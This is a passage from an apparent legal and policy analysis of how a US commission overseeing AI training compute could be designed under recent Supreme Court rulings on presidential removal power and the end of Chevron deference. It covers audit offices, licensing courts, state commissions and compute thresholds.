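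The commission's milder powers would not protect its members from dismissal, because a member is either removable at will or not, and Roberts left room only for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". If Congress passed the example commission with a removal clause anyway, the courts would probably strike out the clause and keep the rest, as the Supreme Court did with earlier agencies. The commission would then have all seven powers, and the president could dismiss its members at any time.

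### The Federal Reserve exception

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The case began in August 2025, when the head of a federal housing agency accused one governor, Lisa Cook, on social media of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. President Trump posted within half an hour that she must resign, and five days after the accusation he announced that he was dismissing her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook, whose term runs until 2038, denied the allegation and sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office during the case.

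In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused to suspend that order. Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The Federal Reserve Act allows removal only "for cause" but doesn't define the term. The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgment of cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough. Roberts rejected both claims. He set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. He also rejected Cook's narrower definition, under which conduct before she took office could never count as cause.

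The Court decided the case on procedural grounds. It had said in 1901 that an official with a fixed, protected term must receive notice and a hearing before removal, and Roberts read that rule into the Federal Reserve Act. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The hearing could be entirely in writing, but a social media post telling her to resign did not qualify.

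Roberts left the president free to try again to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, and the administration renewed its effort in August, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). In October the president set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered her to attend a White House hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that her lawyer replied that she had "no legal obligation" to appear. So even where removal protection survives, it mainly guarantees an official a stated reason for dismissal, time to answer and review by a judge.

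The government had not disputed that the Fed's protection was constitutional, but Thomas did, and Roberts answered him by citing the history of the early national banks. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, had directors who answered only to private shareholders. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, of whom the president could appoint and remove only five. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, although it is far more powerful than the early banks.

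Thomas replied that the early banks had no governmental power. They did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, whereas the Fed's board writes binding rules, imposes penalties and bans people from banking. Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The majority never really answers her, and by *Slaughter*'s own test much of what the board does is executive. Still, the exception is safer than the 5–4 vote suggests, because only Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional. Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett objected to settling a question the parties had not raised.

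The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), infers from the two rulings that the Court might look for founding-era bodies similar to the one in dispute. Early technology regulation offers an AI commission little help in claiming such a tradition. Under the Patent Act of 1790, the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general examined new inventions, and the president could dismiss all three. A steamboat safety law of 1838 is a better precedent for independence, because federal judges appointed the inspectors who checked the boilers. But Congress passed the law almost fifty years after the founding, and in 1852 it put the system under supervising inspectors chosen by the president.

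An advocate could describe the banking tradition more broadly, as a practice of keeping short-term politics out of privately run systems that the whole economy depends on. Barrett asked whether history might support exceptions beyond the Fed, and the majority left the question open. But the broader version would also cover electricity, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's removal protection now looks precarious. If courts accepted a principle that broad, *Slaughter* would apply to very few agencies.

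The Fed also had a reputation that no new agency could match. In *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, law professor Zachary Price suspects that the Court would not have made the exception if "political toadies" had been running the Fed. Kavanaugh openly weighed the consequences, writing that doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. Defenders of AI oversight could make a similar argument about losing control of frontier models, but the founders never addressed that danger.

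Congress might instead give compute oversight to the Fed itself. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to suggest that Congress could assign the Fed "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy", and licensing training runs has little to do with monetary policy. The Court did not say what should happen if Congress made such a transfer. A court might strike down the new power, or it might decide that governors who license AI models must be removable at will, which would endanger the protection of monetary policy too.

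Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) likewise lists as an open question how much executive power the Fed may use while protected from removal. The Fed's protection is more secure when it supervises how banks use AI, because the Court upheld its structure together with its existing enforcement powers. That supervision would cover a bank's lending model, but not a frontier developer's data center.

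### An audit office in Congress

Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them on the president. An AI body that only investigated and reported would therefore be safest inside the legislative branch.

If Congress put such a body in the executive branch, its members' protection from dismissal would be doubtful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, reviews and reports on the government's counterterrorism programs. After President Trump removed two of its members in 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held the removals unlawful in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July, noting that the board belongs to the executive branch. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*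 (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

The best judicial support for shielding members of executive-branch advisory bodies from dismissal is tentative. In a case decided before *Slaughter*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "maybe" the old precedent still covered agencies with "purely advisory functions", and suggested the Commission on Civil Rights as an example, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*.

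The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is a stronger model. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, to a single fifteen-year term with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend candidates. But the statute gives the president no power to dismiss the comptroller general. Congress can do so only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which requires notice, a hearing and one of five listed grounds. Congress could also leave the president out of the appointment, as it does with the Congressional Budget Office. The leaders of the House and Senate choose that office's director, but the office can only advise.

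*Bowsher* limits what such an office may do. A 1985 deficit law required the comptroller general to calculate the spending cuts needed to meet yearly targets and required the president to order them. The Court struck down that part of the law because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. Under the same limit, an AI audit office could tell Congress that a company's latest training run had used more than 10^26 operations. But Congress could not make that finding automatically trigger a license requirement, because the office would then be deciding who must obey the law.

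The office could still audit how the Bureau of Industry and Security decides export licenses, estimate the compute behind new models, and recommend when Congress should change a threshold. It could also publish its findings without clearing them with the White House. If its engineers concluded that a developer had split a training run between sites to stay under a threshold, they could say so publicly, but someone else would have to act on it.

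The office would have trouble getting data, since it could not send inspectors into a data center against the owner's wishes. It would have several partial routes:

- **Federal records.** The GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records, and a similar right would open export license files and whatever companies report to the executive branch. The office would see only what the agencies had chosen to collect, and they might resist. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's first lawsuit for such records, which it had brought against Vice President Dick Cheney, because the comptroller general lacked standing to sue. Congress confirmed the GAO's right to sue in 2017.
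- **Subpoenas from Congress.** A committee can demand documents from a private company when it needs them to consider legislation, and it can use the office's engineers to read them. The Senate can ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies. Criminal charges for defying one depend on the Justice Department.
- **Government contracts.** The GAO can already examine certain records of some federal contractors. Congress could require developers that sell AI to the government to open their compute records too, although a company could avoid the duty by giving up the contracts.
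- **Reports with a second recipient.** A statute could oblige companies to report to the Commerce Department and send a copy to the audit office. Commerce would enforce the duty, so a president who opposed it could let compliance lapse.

Only a subpoena lets Congress demand new information from an unwilling company without help from the executive branch. A committee has to vote for the subpoena or authorize its chair to issue it, so the office would depend on the politicians it serves. The office could supplement these routes with public information, since large data centers are hard to hide.

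Congress has already closed one office of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to advise it on new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office and could issue subpoenas. The office published about 750 reports. It closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority ended its funding, but Congress never repealed the law that created it. In his *Cook* dissent, Thomas listed hundreds of provisions that set fixed terms of office, including the one for the director of this closed office.

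A president's allies in Congress could do the same to an AI audit office. They would need to control only one chamber, because an office that depends on annual appropriations can lose its money if either chamber refuses to renew them. Permanent funding would make the office harder to close, but a later Congress could repeal that funding.

President Trump also tried to dismiss an official in the legislative branch, Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court let her stay in office while she sues, but said that its order was not a ruling on the merits. Her office administers copyright law, which gives the president an argument for removing her that he would not have against the head of an office that only writes reports.

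### A court for licensing disputes

Ordinary federal judges serve for life under Article III of the Constitution, and no president can dismiss them. Congress has also created courts outside Article III, whose judges serve fixed terms. These include the Tax Court, which hears federal tax disputes, and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. At the argument in *Slaughter*, the government's lawyer said that protection for these judges raised a "different set of questions", and the Supreme Court left them open. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) examines whether such courts can stay independent after the ruling.

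Judges on a court like the Tax Court have a stronger case for protection than commissioners do, but it is far from secure. Roberts wrote in a footnote that judges in the District of Columbia and the territories do not exercise the president's power, so Congress may protect them from removal. That reasoning depends on Congress's special authority to govern those places, so it would not cover a national AI court. In 1991 the Supreme Court said that the Tax Court exercises judicial power, but four justices thought its power was executive. An appeals court placed the Tax Court in the executive branch in 2014, and Congress responded the next year by declaring it independent of that branch, but that declaration doesn't bind the Supreme Court.

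An AI court could hear appeals from companies refused a license to train a model. Congress could protect the court's judges by copying the removal rules of either of two existing courts. The president can remove a Tax Court judge only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and only after a public hearing. A judge of the Court of Federal Claims can be removed only by the judges of a higher court, not by the president.

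The specialized court probably could not impose fines itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. The same reasoning may well cover penalties for breaking AI rules. License refusals are easier to send to a specialized court, because the company is asking for permission that only the government can grant.

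An independent court would also correct only some of the regulator's mistakes. Companies will appeal when they are refused a license but have no reason to complain when they get one too easily, so a court limited to refusals would not review licenses that were granted too easily. It would protect developers from a hostile president, but it would do nothing about a president who told the licensing agency to approve everything. Congress could let outsiders challenge approvals, but if they lost, they could appeal to an ordinary federal court only by showing that the license had injured them personally, which is difficult when the risk is to everyone.

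Protection from dismissal would be at greater risk for an AI appeals board inside the executive branch than for a separate court. In *Wilcox*, the Supreme Court thought that even the board that hears federal employees' appeals, which works much like a court, probably has considerable executive power.

A court of life-tenured judges would be the safest choice. The Court of International Trade, a specialist court that hears customs and trade disputes, already has such judges under Article III. A similar AI court would avoid the question that *Slaughter* left open. But it could act only when someone brought a case, and the president could still dismiss the officials who make the initial licensing decisions.

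### State commissions

Only a state commission could combine all seven powers with removal protection. *Slaughter* concerns the president's power under the federal Constitution, while a state's own constitution and laws determine whom its governor may dismiss. California, for example, strongly protects the members of its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity and other utilities. The governor appoints the five members to six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove one, by a two-thirds vote in each house and for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

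States can also divide the power to appoint a regulator's members among several officials or bodies, but Congress could not do the same for a federal regulator with executive power. The governor of California chooses two of the five board members of the state's privacy agency, and the attorney general, the Senate and the speaker of the Assembly choose one each. Each may dismiss their own appointees at will, but none controls a majority of the board.

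Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, which uses neither model, developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general enforces the law. A commission with the example commission's powers would go much further than that.

A state body's main weakness would be that it could inspect data centers and keep a register of chips only on its own territory, while a developer could train its next model in another state. California could respond by regulating companies that sell AI services to its residents, wherever they trained their models. This would give it influence over developers that want its market, but would not give its inspectors access to data centers in Texas.

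Federal law can also displace state law, either because Congress says so explicitly or because a court finds that the state law obstructs federal policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A state chip registry designed to keep hardware away from foreign buyers would face a similar objection. A state safety license for domestic training runs would be easier to defend while no federal license exists. Lawfare reports that the FTC, now under presidential control, already claims that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws. A president might therefore use federal law to take away a state commission's powers, even without being able to dismiss its commissioners.

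Congress also could not order state commissions to enforce a federal compute law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government may not compel state officers to carry out a federal program. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress could otherwise reduce the president's power by having state officers execute its laws. States may volunteer, and many run federal environmental programs, but they do so under the supervision of a federal agency that answers to the president.

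## How does the end of Chevron deference limit an AI commission?

A commission whose members the president can dismiss at will must still convince judges that the law allows its actions. For forty years Chevron deference made that easier, because courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), two years before *Slaughter*. An AI commission would therefore depend much more on how precisely Congress described its powers.

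### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

*Chevron* (1984) concerned the Clean Air Act, which required permits for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Act did not make clear whether "source" meant the whole plant or each machine.

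The Court upheld the EPA's reading and gave judges a two-step test. At step one, they used the ordinary tools of interpretation to find out whether Congress had settled the question. If it had, they applied that answer. If the law was silent or ambiguous, they went on to step two, where they had to accept any permissible agency reading, even if they would have read the law differently. If the agency later changed its reading, the new one received the same deference.

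*Loper Bright* began as a challenge to a rule that made Atlantic herring boats pay for the federal observers they carried. Two appeals courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Six justices overruled *Chevron* without deciding whether the rule was valid. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passes it, and courts must reject any other reading an agency adopts. An ambiguity doesn't by itself give the agency power to choose among meanings.

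Judges may still give weight to an agency's interpretation of a law, but they never have to agree with it. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* weight, after a 1944 case. An interpretation is more persuasive if it is thorough, dates from around the time the law passed, has stayed the same since, and rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or to regulate as it finds "appropriate". A court then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within it.

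The ruling concerns only the meaning of the law. The 1946 Act separately requires courts to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and Roberts left that in place. For the example commission, the work would divide as follows:

| Kind of question | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the law | Does "training" include later fine-tuning by another company? | The court, unless Congress told the commission to define the word |
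| Fact | Did this run use more than 10^26 operations? | The commission, if the evidence supports its finding |
| Policy within a delegated power | Should the threshold fall to 10^25? | The commission, if it gives good reasons |

The Supreme Court confirmed in May 2025 that courts should still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a planned railway in Utah, it told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' technical judgments in environmental reviews.

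### Justice Kagan's AI example

Some legal terms are hard to interpret without technical knowledge. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a law on biological medicines and asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". She had made the same argument with AI as her example in January 2024, at the Supreme Court hearing in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*.

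Kagan guessed that the next big piece of legislation would be about AI. She asked Roman Martinez, the lawyer for the fishing companies, to imagine that it gave an agency many powers but left gaps, because "Congress can hardly see a week in the future." She thought Congress would want people who know about AI to fill those gaps. She added that agency officials, unlike judges, consult the public and report to an elected president. Martinez replied that Congress should set the rules for AI and could leave some policy to agencies, but that courts must interpret the laws it writes.

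Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Congress could still give agencies flexibility without *Chevron* by using broad words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate." An agency told to set limits in those terms can respond to conditions five or ten years later without returning to Congress. Martinez agreed, and Roberts used both words as examples in his opinion.

That solution would not help with a word that seemed clear when Congress chose it, because it works only for gaps that Congress can foresee. Suppose a law counts the operations "used to train" a model, and developers then start using most of their compute to have older models write training data for newer ones. A judge would have to decide whether that compute counts.

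Kagan also asked whether Congress could pass a law restoring *Chevron*. Martinez said no, because interpreting the law is a core judicial power. The majority left the question open by relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 instead of the Constitution, so courts might strike down a general instruction to defer to an AI commission.

*Slaughter* has since strengthened Kagan's argument that an agency deserves deference partly because it answers to an elected president. That was harder to argue for a commission when presidents could not dismiss its members at will. Presidents can now dismiss commissioners as freely as cabinet secretaries, but courts no longer apply *Chevron* deference.

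### Two ways to write a compute threshold

Suppose Congress creates the example commission under one of two laws. The risk law requires a license to train models "posing catastrophic risk" and leaves the rest to the commission. The threshold law requires a license to train models above a set amount of compute, initially 10^26 operations. The commission may raise or lower that amount by rule after considering what smaller models can do in safety tests, how much compute developers now need to reach a given level of ability, and what licensing costs them.

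The commission begins with a threshold of 10^26 operations under either law. Two years later, its tests show that some models trained with a fifth of that compute can give dangerous help with biological weapons. It lowers the threshold to 10^25, and a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations sues.

Under the risk law, the court first has to decide what "posing catastrophic risk" means. The developer argues that Congress meant a danger shown for a particular model, and that the amount of compute doesn't show whether any one model is dangerous. The commission answers that Congress required a license before training, when there is no finished model to test, so it must have allowed the commission to regulate by category. The commission's argument is good, but it now wins only if the judges think its reading is the best one, whereas under *Chevron* a reasonable reading would have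 been enough.

The commission's expertise would be of limited help. A court should take its test results seriously, because they are facts within its specialty. But they show what some models can do, and the dispute is over whether the law permits any rule based on compute. The commission's earlier choice of 10^26 could also count against it if the new rule depended on a new interpretation of the law, because consistency is one factor in how much weight a court gives an agency's view.

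If the developer wins on the meaning of the law, the commission can't save the rule with further testing. It would have to appeal, ask Congress for new wording, or try to prove the danger of each planned model separately. Congress could make such a loss less likely by adding a few words to the law. In a footnote, Roberts cited a pollution law that applies when discharges would do certain harm "in the judgment of" the EPA's head. Requiring a license for models that "in the Commission's judgment" pose catastrophic risk would grant discretion much more clearly.

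The legal question is easy under the threshold law because Congress told the commission to set the number and allowed the commission to lower or raise it. The court would still enforce the outer limits of that power. If the law had said only that the commission could "modify" the threshold, the developer could cite *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court held that a power to modify requirements did not include fundamental changes. A tenfold cut would probably survive that argument, but a cut to 10^20, which would bring in small research models, might not.

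In the rest of the case, the court would review the commission's reasons, asking whether it considered the three criteria, answered serious objections and explained why it chose 10^25 instead of, say, 5 × 10^25. The commission would also have to acknowledge that it was changing course and consider companies that had planned around the old number. The change would be considerable, because if the compute in frontier runs doubles every six months, a tenfold cut extends the license requirement to runs as large as the frontier runs of about 20 months earlier.

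Judges can be demanding when they review an agency's reasoning. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because officials had not considered simply requiring airbags. But an agency that loses because of poor reasoning can usually gather more evidence and try again, which it usually can't do if the court rejects its reading of the law.

The nearest existing parallel is the minimum salary that managers must earn before employers can deny them overtime pay. Congress exempted executives from overtime but told the Labor Department to define the term by regulation. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the department's power to use a salary minimum because Congress had explicitly delegated the definition. Two months later a federal judge in Texas struck down a large increase in the minimum, finding that it made pay matter more than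 the job duties in the statute. An AI commission with clear power to set a numerical threshold could likewise lose in court if the threshold it chose defeated the purpose of the law.

The threshold law would also need to let the commission define "training compute", because a numerical threshold is of little use if a court decides which operations count toward it. Congress could adapt the wording of a nuclear safety law quoted in *Loper Bright*, which covers defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Similar words after "training compute" would let the commission decide how to treat fine-tuning, distillation and runs split between sites.

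### The record in the lower courts

Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months, nearly twice *Chevron*'s average rate over forty years, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). In roughly the first fourteen months after the ruling, agencies won 57% of the disputes studied over the meaning of the laws they administer, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. The 57% figure comes from the center's study *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026).

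The center, which favors strong regulation, also found that courts apply the decision inconsistently and share no real framework. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the ruling, accepts the drop in win rates in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) and welcomes it as a sign that judges are again deciding what the law is.

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covers 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 71% of the time overall. The courts applied *Chevron* in 77% of the cases, and the agencies' win rate was almost 25 percentage points higher in those cases than in the rest. This implies that agencies won about 77% of the time with *Chevron* and a little over half the time without it. The new rate of 57% is therefore close to what one would expect if judges simply stopped deferring. The comparison is rough, because companies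 now bring different cases and agencies may be writing more cautious rules.

The ruling has hurt agencies without crippling them. Shaw's *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* reports on a January 2026 panel of tax lawyers who discussed a revival of *Skidmore*. Commentators had predicted a rush of health care lawsuits, and *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, by Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen, confirms that challengers did go after the most controversial interpretations. The ruling also matters when an agency acts against a single company. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* (2026) lists a case that arose from the National Labor Relations Board's action against a bourbon distillery.

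These win rates probably overstate the danger to a new AI commission. Most of the disputes involve laws that Congress wrote before or during the *Chevron* era, when it had less reason to spell out every delegation. Congress could write an AI law with *Loper Bright* in mind. But legislators often leave words vague because they cannot agree on clearer ones, and a commission created by such a compromise would be vulnerable to legal challenges.

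### Does the ruling restrain presidents too?

Defenders of *Loper Bright* argue that it protects the public from changes in the law's meaning whenever a new administration takes office. Their favorite example is broadband. Federal law regulates "telecommunications services" more strictly than "information services", and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeatedly switched broadband between the two. Paul Clement, who represented another group of fishing companies, told the justices at the *Loper Bright* hearing that broadband cannot be "one on a Tuesday and the next on a Thursday". Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the technology itself changes. Clement conceded that fitting modern broadband into a 1996 law was hard but insisted that there was one right answer.

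The FCC switched back to the stricter category in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used *Loper Bright* to hold that broadband is an information service. A future FCC cannot restore the stricter category on its own authority, even if a president wants it to. This stability matters more after *Slaughter*, because a president can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to adopt his reading of a law.

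But reversals may have been less common than the broadband story suggests. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack examined decisions of the appeals court in Washington from 2004 onward and found that agencies rarely reversed an interpretation once the court had upheld it under *Chevron*, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. Their article, *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, warns that courts could cause more instability by reopening those decisions. The past may be a poor guide, though, since commissioners who expected to keep their jobs had less reason to follow each new president.

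The FTC's claim that federal law overrides some state AI laws shows how the end of Chevron deference could limit an AI commission. Branch notes that the FTC admitted its statute does not expressly override those laws, and that the agency's position closely follows the administration's AI policy. A court would not have to defer to that position. Branch quotes an earlier Supreme Court decision that agencies have no special authority over whether federal law overrides state law unless Congress grants it.

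*Loper Bright* does far less to restrain a president where Congress has explicitly granted discretion. Under the threshold law, a president who wanted less regulation could replace the commissioners with people willing to raise the threshold to 10^28. The new commissioners would have to apply the criteria and explain their decision, but a court would review it as deferentially as it reviewed the earlier cut to 10^25. Under the risk law, judges would decide what "catastrophic risk" means, and neither the experts nor the president could change that meaning. So the clear delegation that best protects an expert commission from judges also gives the president the most room to redirect it. Congress could limit that power by writing a maximum threshold into the law, though the commission would lose some flexibility.

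The ruling also does not apply when an agency simply fails to enforce the law. Since 1985, courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to bring a case, so a president could tell the commission to stop suing without changing any legal definition.

### Major questions and nondelegation

Two doctrines limit what an agency may do with a power Congress has granted it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to stop the EPA from pushing electricity producers away from coal under a general clause of the Clean Air Act.

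A law that explicitly requires licenses for large training runs would clearly authorize the commission's main work. An existing agency would have more trouble licensing frontier models under an old law, as the FTC would if it relied on its power over "unfair" practices. The new commission could also face a challenge under the major questions doctrine if it stretched its powers, for example by treating its authority to license individual runs as authority to ban all frontier training.

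The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can give an agency. Because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, a law must contain enough guidance that the agency is carrying out Congress's policy rather than inventing its own. The Court has not struck down a federal law for giving a public agency too much power since the 1930s. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service through charges the FCC sets on telecommunications companies. It also rejected an objection to the role of the private company that helps run the fund.

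Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The Court refused to require the numerical cap on charges that the challengers wanted. The threshold law, with its starting number and criteria, would easily pass Kagan's test. The risk law would probably pass too, since the Court has long accepted standards as loose as the "public interest".

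### Fines and juries

The right to a jury trial recognized in *SEC v. Jarkesy* makes the commission's power to fine companies after in-house hearings less secure. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried the case before its own judge and fined him $300,000. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Jarkesy, reasoning that a fine meant to punish is the kind of remedy that only courts of law could traditionally impose, and that the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud.

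The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed in-house fines for breaking workplace safety rules. It treated those rules as technical standards with no equivalent in older judge-made law. A fine for lying about the size of an AI training run resembles a fine for fraud, so the company could probably demand a jury, but a fine for failing to install a power meter is closer to the workplace safety fines in *Atlas Roofing*.

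The commission could avoid the problem by seeking fines in federal court, where a jury is available, but that would be slower, and a model might be obsolete before the trial ended. In-house orders to stop training are legally safer than in-house fines, because the jury right mainly concerns claims for money. Stopping a training run also matters more than punishing the developer later when the danger is urgent.

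### Gorsuch's concurrence

In a *Slaughter* concurrence that no other justice joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that judges should now use these limits more aggressively. Like Sotomayor, he thought Congress might not have given commissions such broad powers if it had expected presidents to control them. He added that the White House now controls the commissions' power to judge disputes in-house.

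Gorsuch was especially concerned about a president who coordinates several agencies. He wrote that a company out of favor might survive an FCC investigation, but perhaps not an FTC rule against its business practices followed by an in-house case before another regulator. An AI commission would add the power to refuse a developer permission to train its next model.

Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take such powers back. It can grant them by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them can veto a repeal, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. He concluded that "this Court has some work to do" and wanted judges to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, the major questions doctrine, the jury right and the rule against vague laws, which requires Congress to define what conduct is punishable. Some justices had hesitated to apply such limits strictly because they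 valued expert agencies. Gorsuch thought that reason no longer applied once the experts had lost their protection from dismissal.

His argument fits old laws better than new ones. A Congress that created an AI commission today would know that the president could dismiss the commissioners, so nobody could claim that Congress had granted the commission's powers by mistake. But the veto problem would be just as serious for a new law, and Gorsuch's view that only Congress may make laws regulating private conduct applies to old and new laws alike.

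Gorsuch does not appear to have a majority for a much stricter nondelegation rule. Only Thomas and Alito joined his dissent in *Consumers' Research*. Kavanaugh voted with the majority but wrote separately that broad delegations are more troubling when the agency is independent of the president. *Slaughter* therefore removes one of Kavanaugh's reasons for concern about delegation, even though it gives Gorsuch another.

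If Gorsuch's view prevailed, the risk law would be the most likely to be struck down. A developer deciding whether to start a training run can calculate how many operations it will use, but cannot know whether a court will later decide that the model posed a catastrophic risk. Courts might strike down even the threshold law, because it lets the commission change who must obey. Congress would then have to put the threshold in the statute and pass a new law to change it.

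## Would independence protect compute oversight from political pressure?

Judges can strike down a rule that goes beyond the law, but they can do little when a president tells a regulator to go easy on a company or trades a license for something he wants. Removal protection is meant to guard against this kind of pressure. Recent disputes over chips and AI models suggest it would have helped in some cases, but less than its defenders hope, because much of the pressure came through offices that were never independent.

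### The commitment problem

A president who relaxes limits on compute benefits quickly, as companies announce new data centers and share prices rise. The harm may come years later, under another president. Suppose loosening a license rule would bring 10 units of benefit this year and 30 units of expected harm spread evenly over the next 15 years. The country would lose 20 units overall, but a president with three years left would see all 10 units of benefit and only 6 of harm while in office, so loosening the rule would look like a gain.

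A president who sincerely wants strict rules may also struggle to convince developers that the rules will last. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can announce the best long-term policy and still have good reason to abandon it later, and people who foresee this won't believe the announcement. A developer that expects the president to relent once it has spent billions on a data center can build first and ask for a license afterwards.

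Strict controls also give a president leverage over developers. A developer that needs permission for each large training run has a lot to lose from a refusal, so a president could ask for money, political support or changes to its products in return for approval. Jamison's worry about the hold-up problem, in which a government changes the rules after a company has invested, applies here too.

The case for independence is that it gives these decisions to people who gain little from the short-term benefit and can't lose their jobs for refusing. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the Federal Reserve as an example. A president who controlled it directly might overstimulate the economy before every election, even if that did lasting damage.

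Long terms are not enough by themselves. With the same invented numbers, a commissioner starting a seven-year term would see 14 units of harm before leaving and would refuse to loosen the rule, while one with four years left would see only 8 and might agree. So the argument also depends on commissioners caring about what happens after they leave, perhaps because they believe in the law's purpose or value their standing among other experts.

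Independence also commits the government to the views of the sitting commissioners. If a president appoints people who think frontier AI poses little danger, removal protection shields them from a later president elected on a promise of tighter rules.

### How quickly a president can change the majority

On a commission with five seats and seven-year terms, an average of 5/7 of a seat opens each year, or about 2.9 seats in four years. That is just short of the three that make a majority, but the timing varies. On the FTC's calendar, five terms end in five successive years and none ends in the next two, so a new president can start at any of seven points in the cycle. The third seat opens in the president's third year from three of those points and in the fourth year from one. From the other three, it opens only in the fifth year, after a one-term president has left.

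In practice, presidents rarely wait that long, because they usually inherit some members of their own party. A president who faces a 3–2 majority of the other party needs only one of those three seats, and one often opens because a member resigns by custom. Lina Khan's resignation in 2025, which no law required, let Trump nominate a third Republican to the FTC.

If members could be removed at will, the same president could change the majority in a day by dismissing two of the three opposing members. The remaining three could carry on the commission's work. The Senate could reject his new nominees but could not reinstate the members he dismissed. Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* describes the extreme case, in which a president keeps dismissing members until only the chair is left.

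Delay matters more for AI than for most industries. If the compute used in frontier training runs doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in four years. A holdover majority could keep a sound threshold in place through a hostile presidency, but it could just as easily keep one that this growth had made obsolete.

### Nvidia's sales to China

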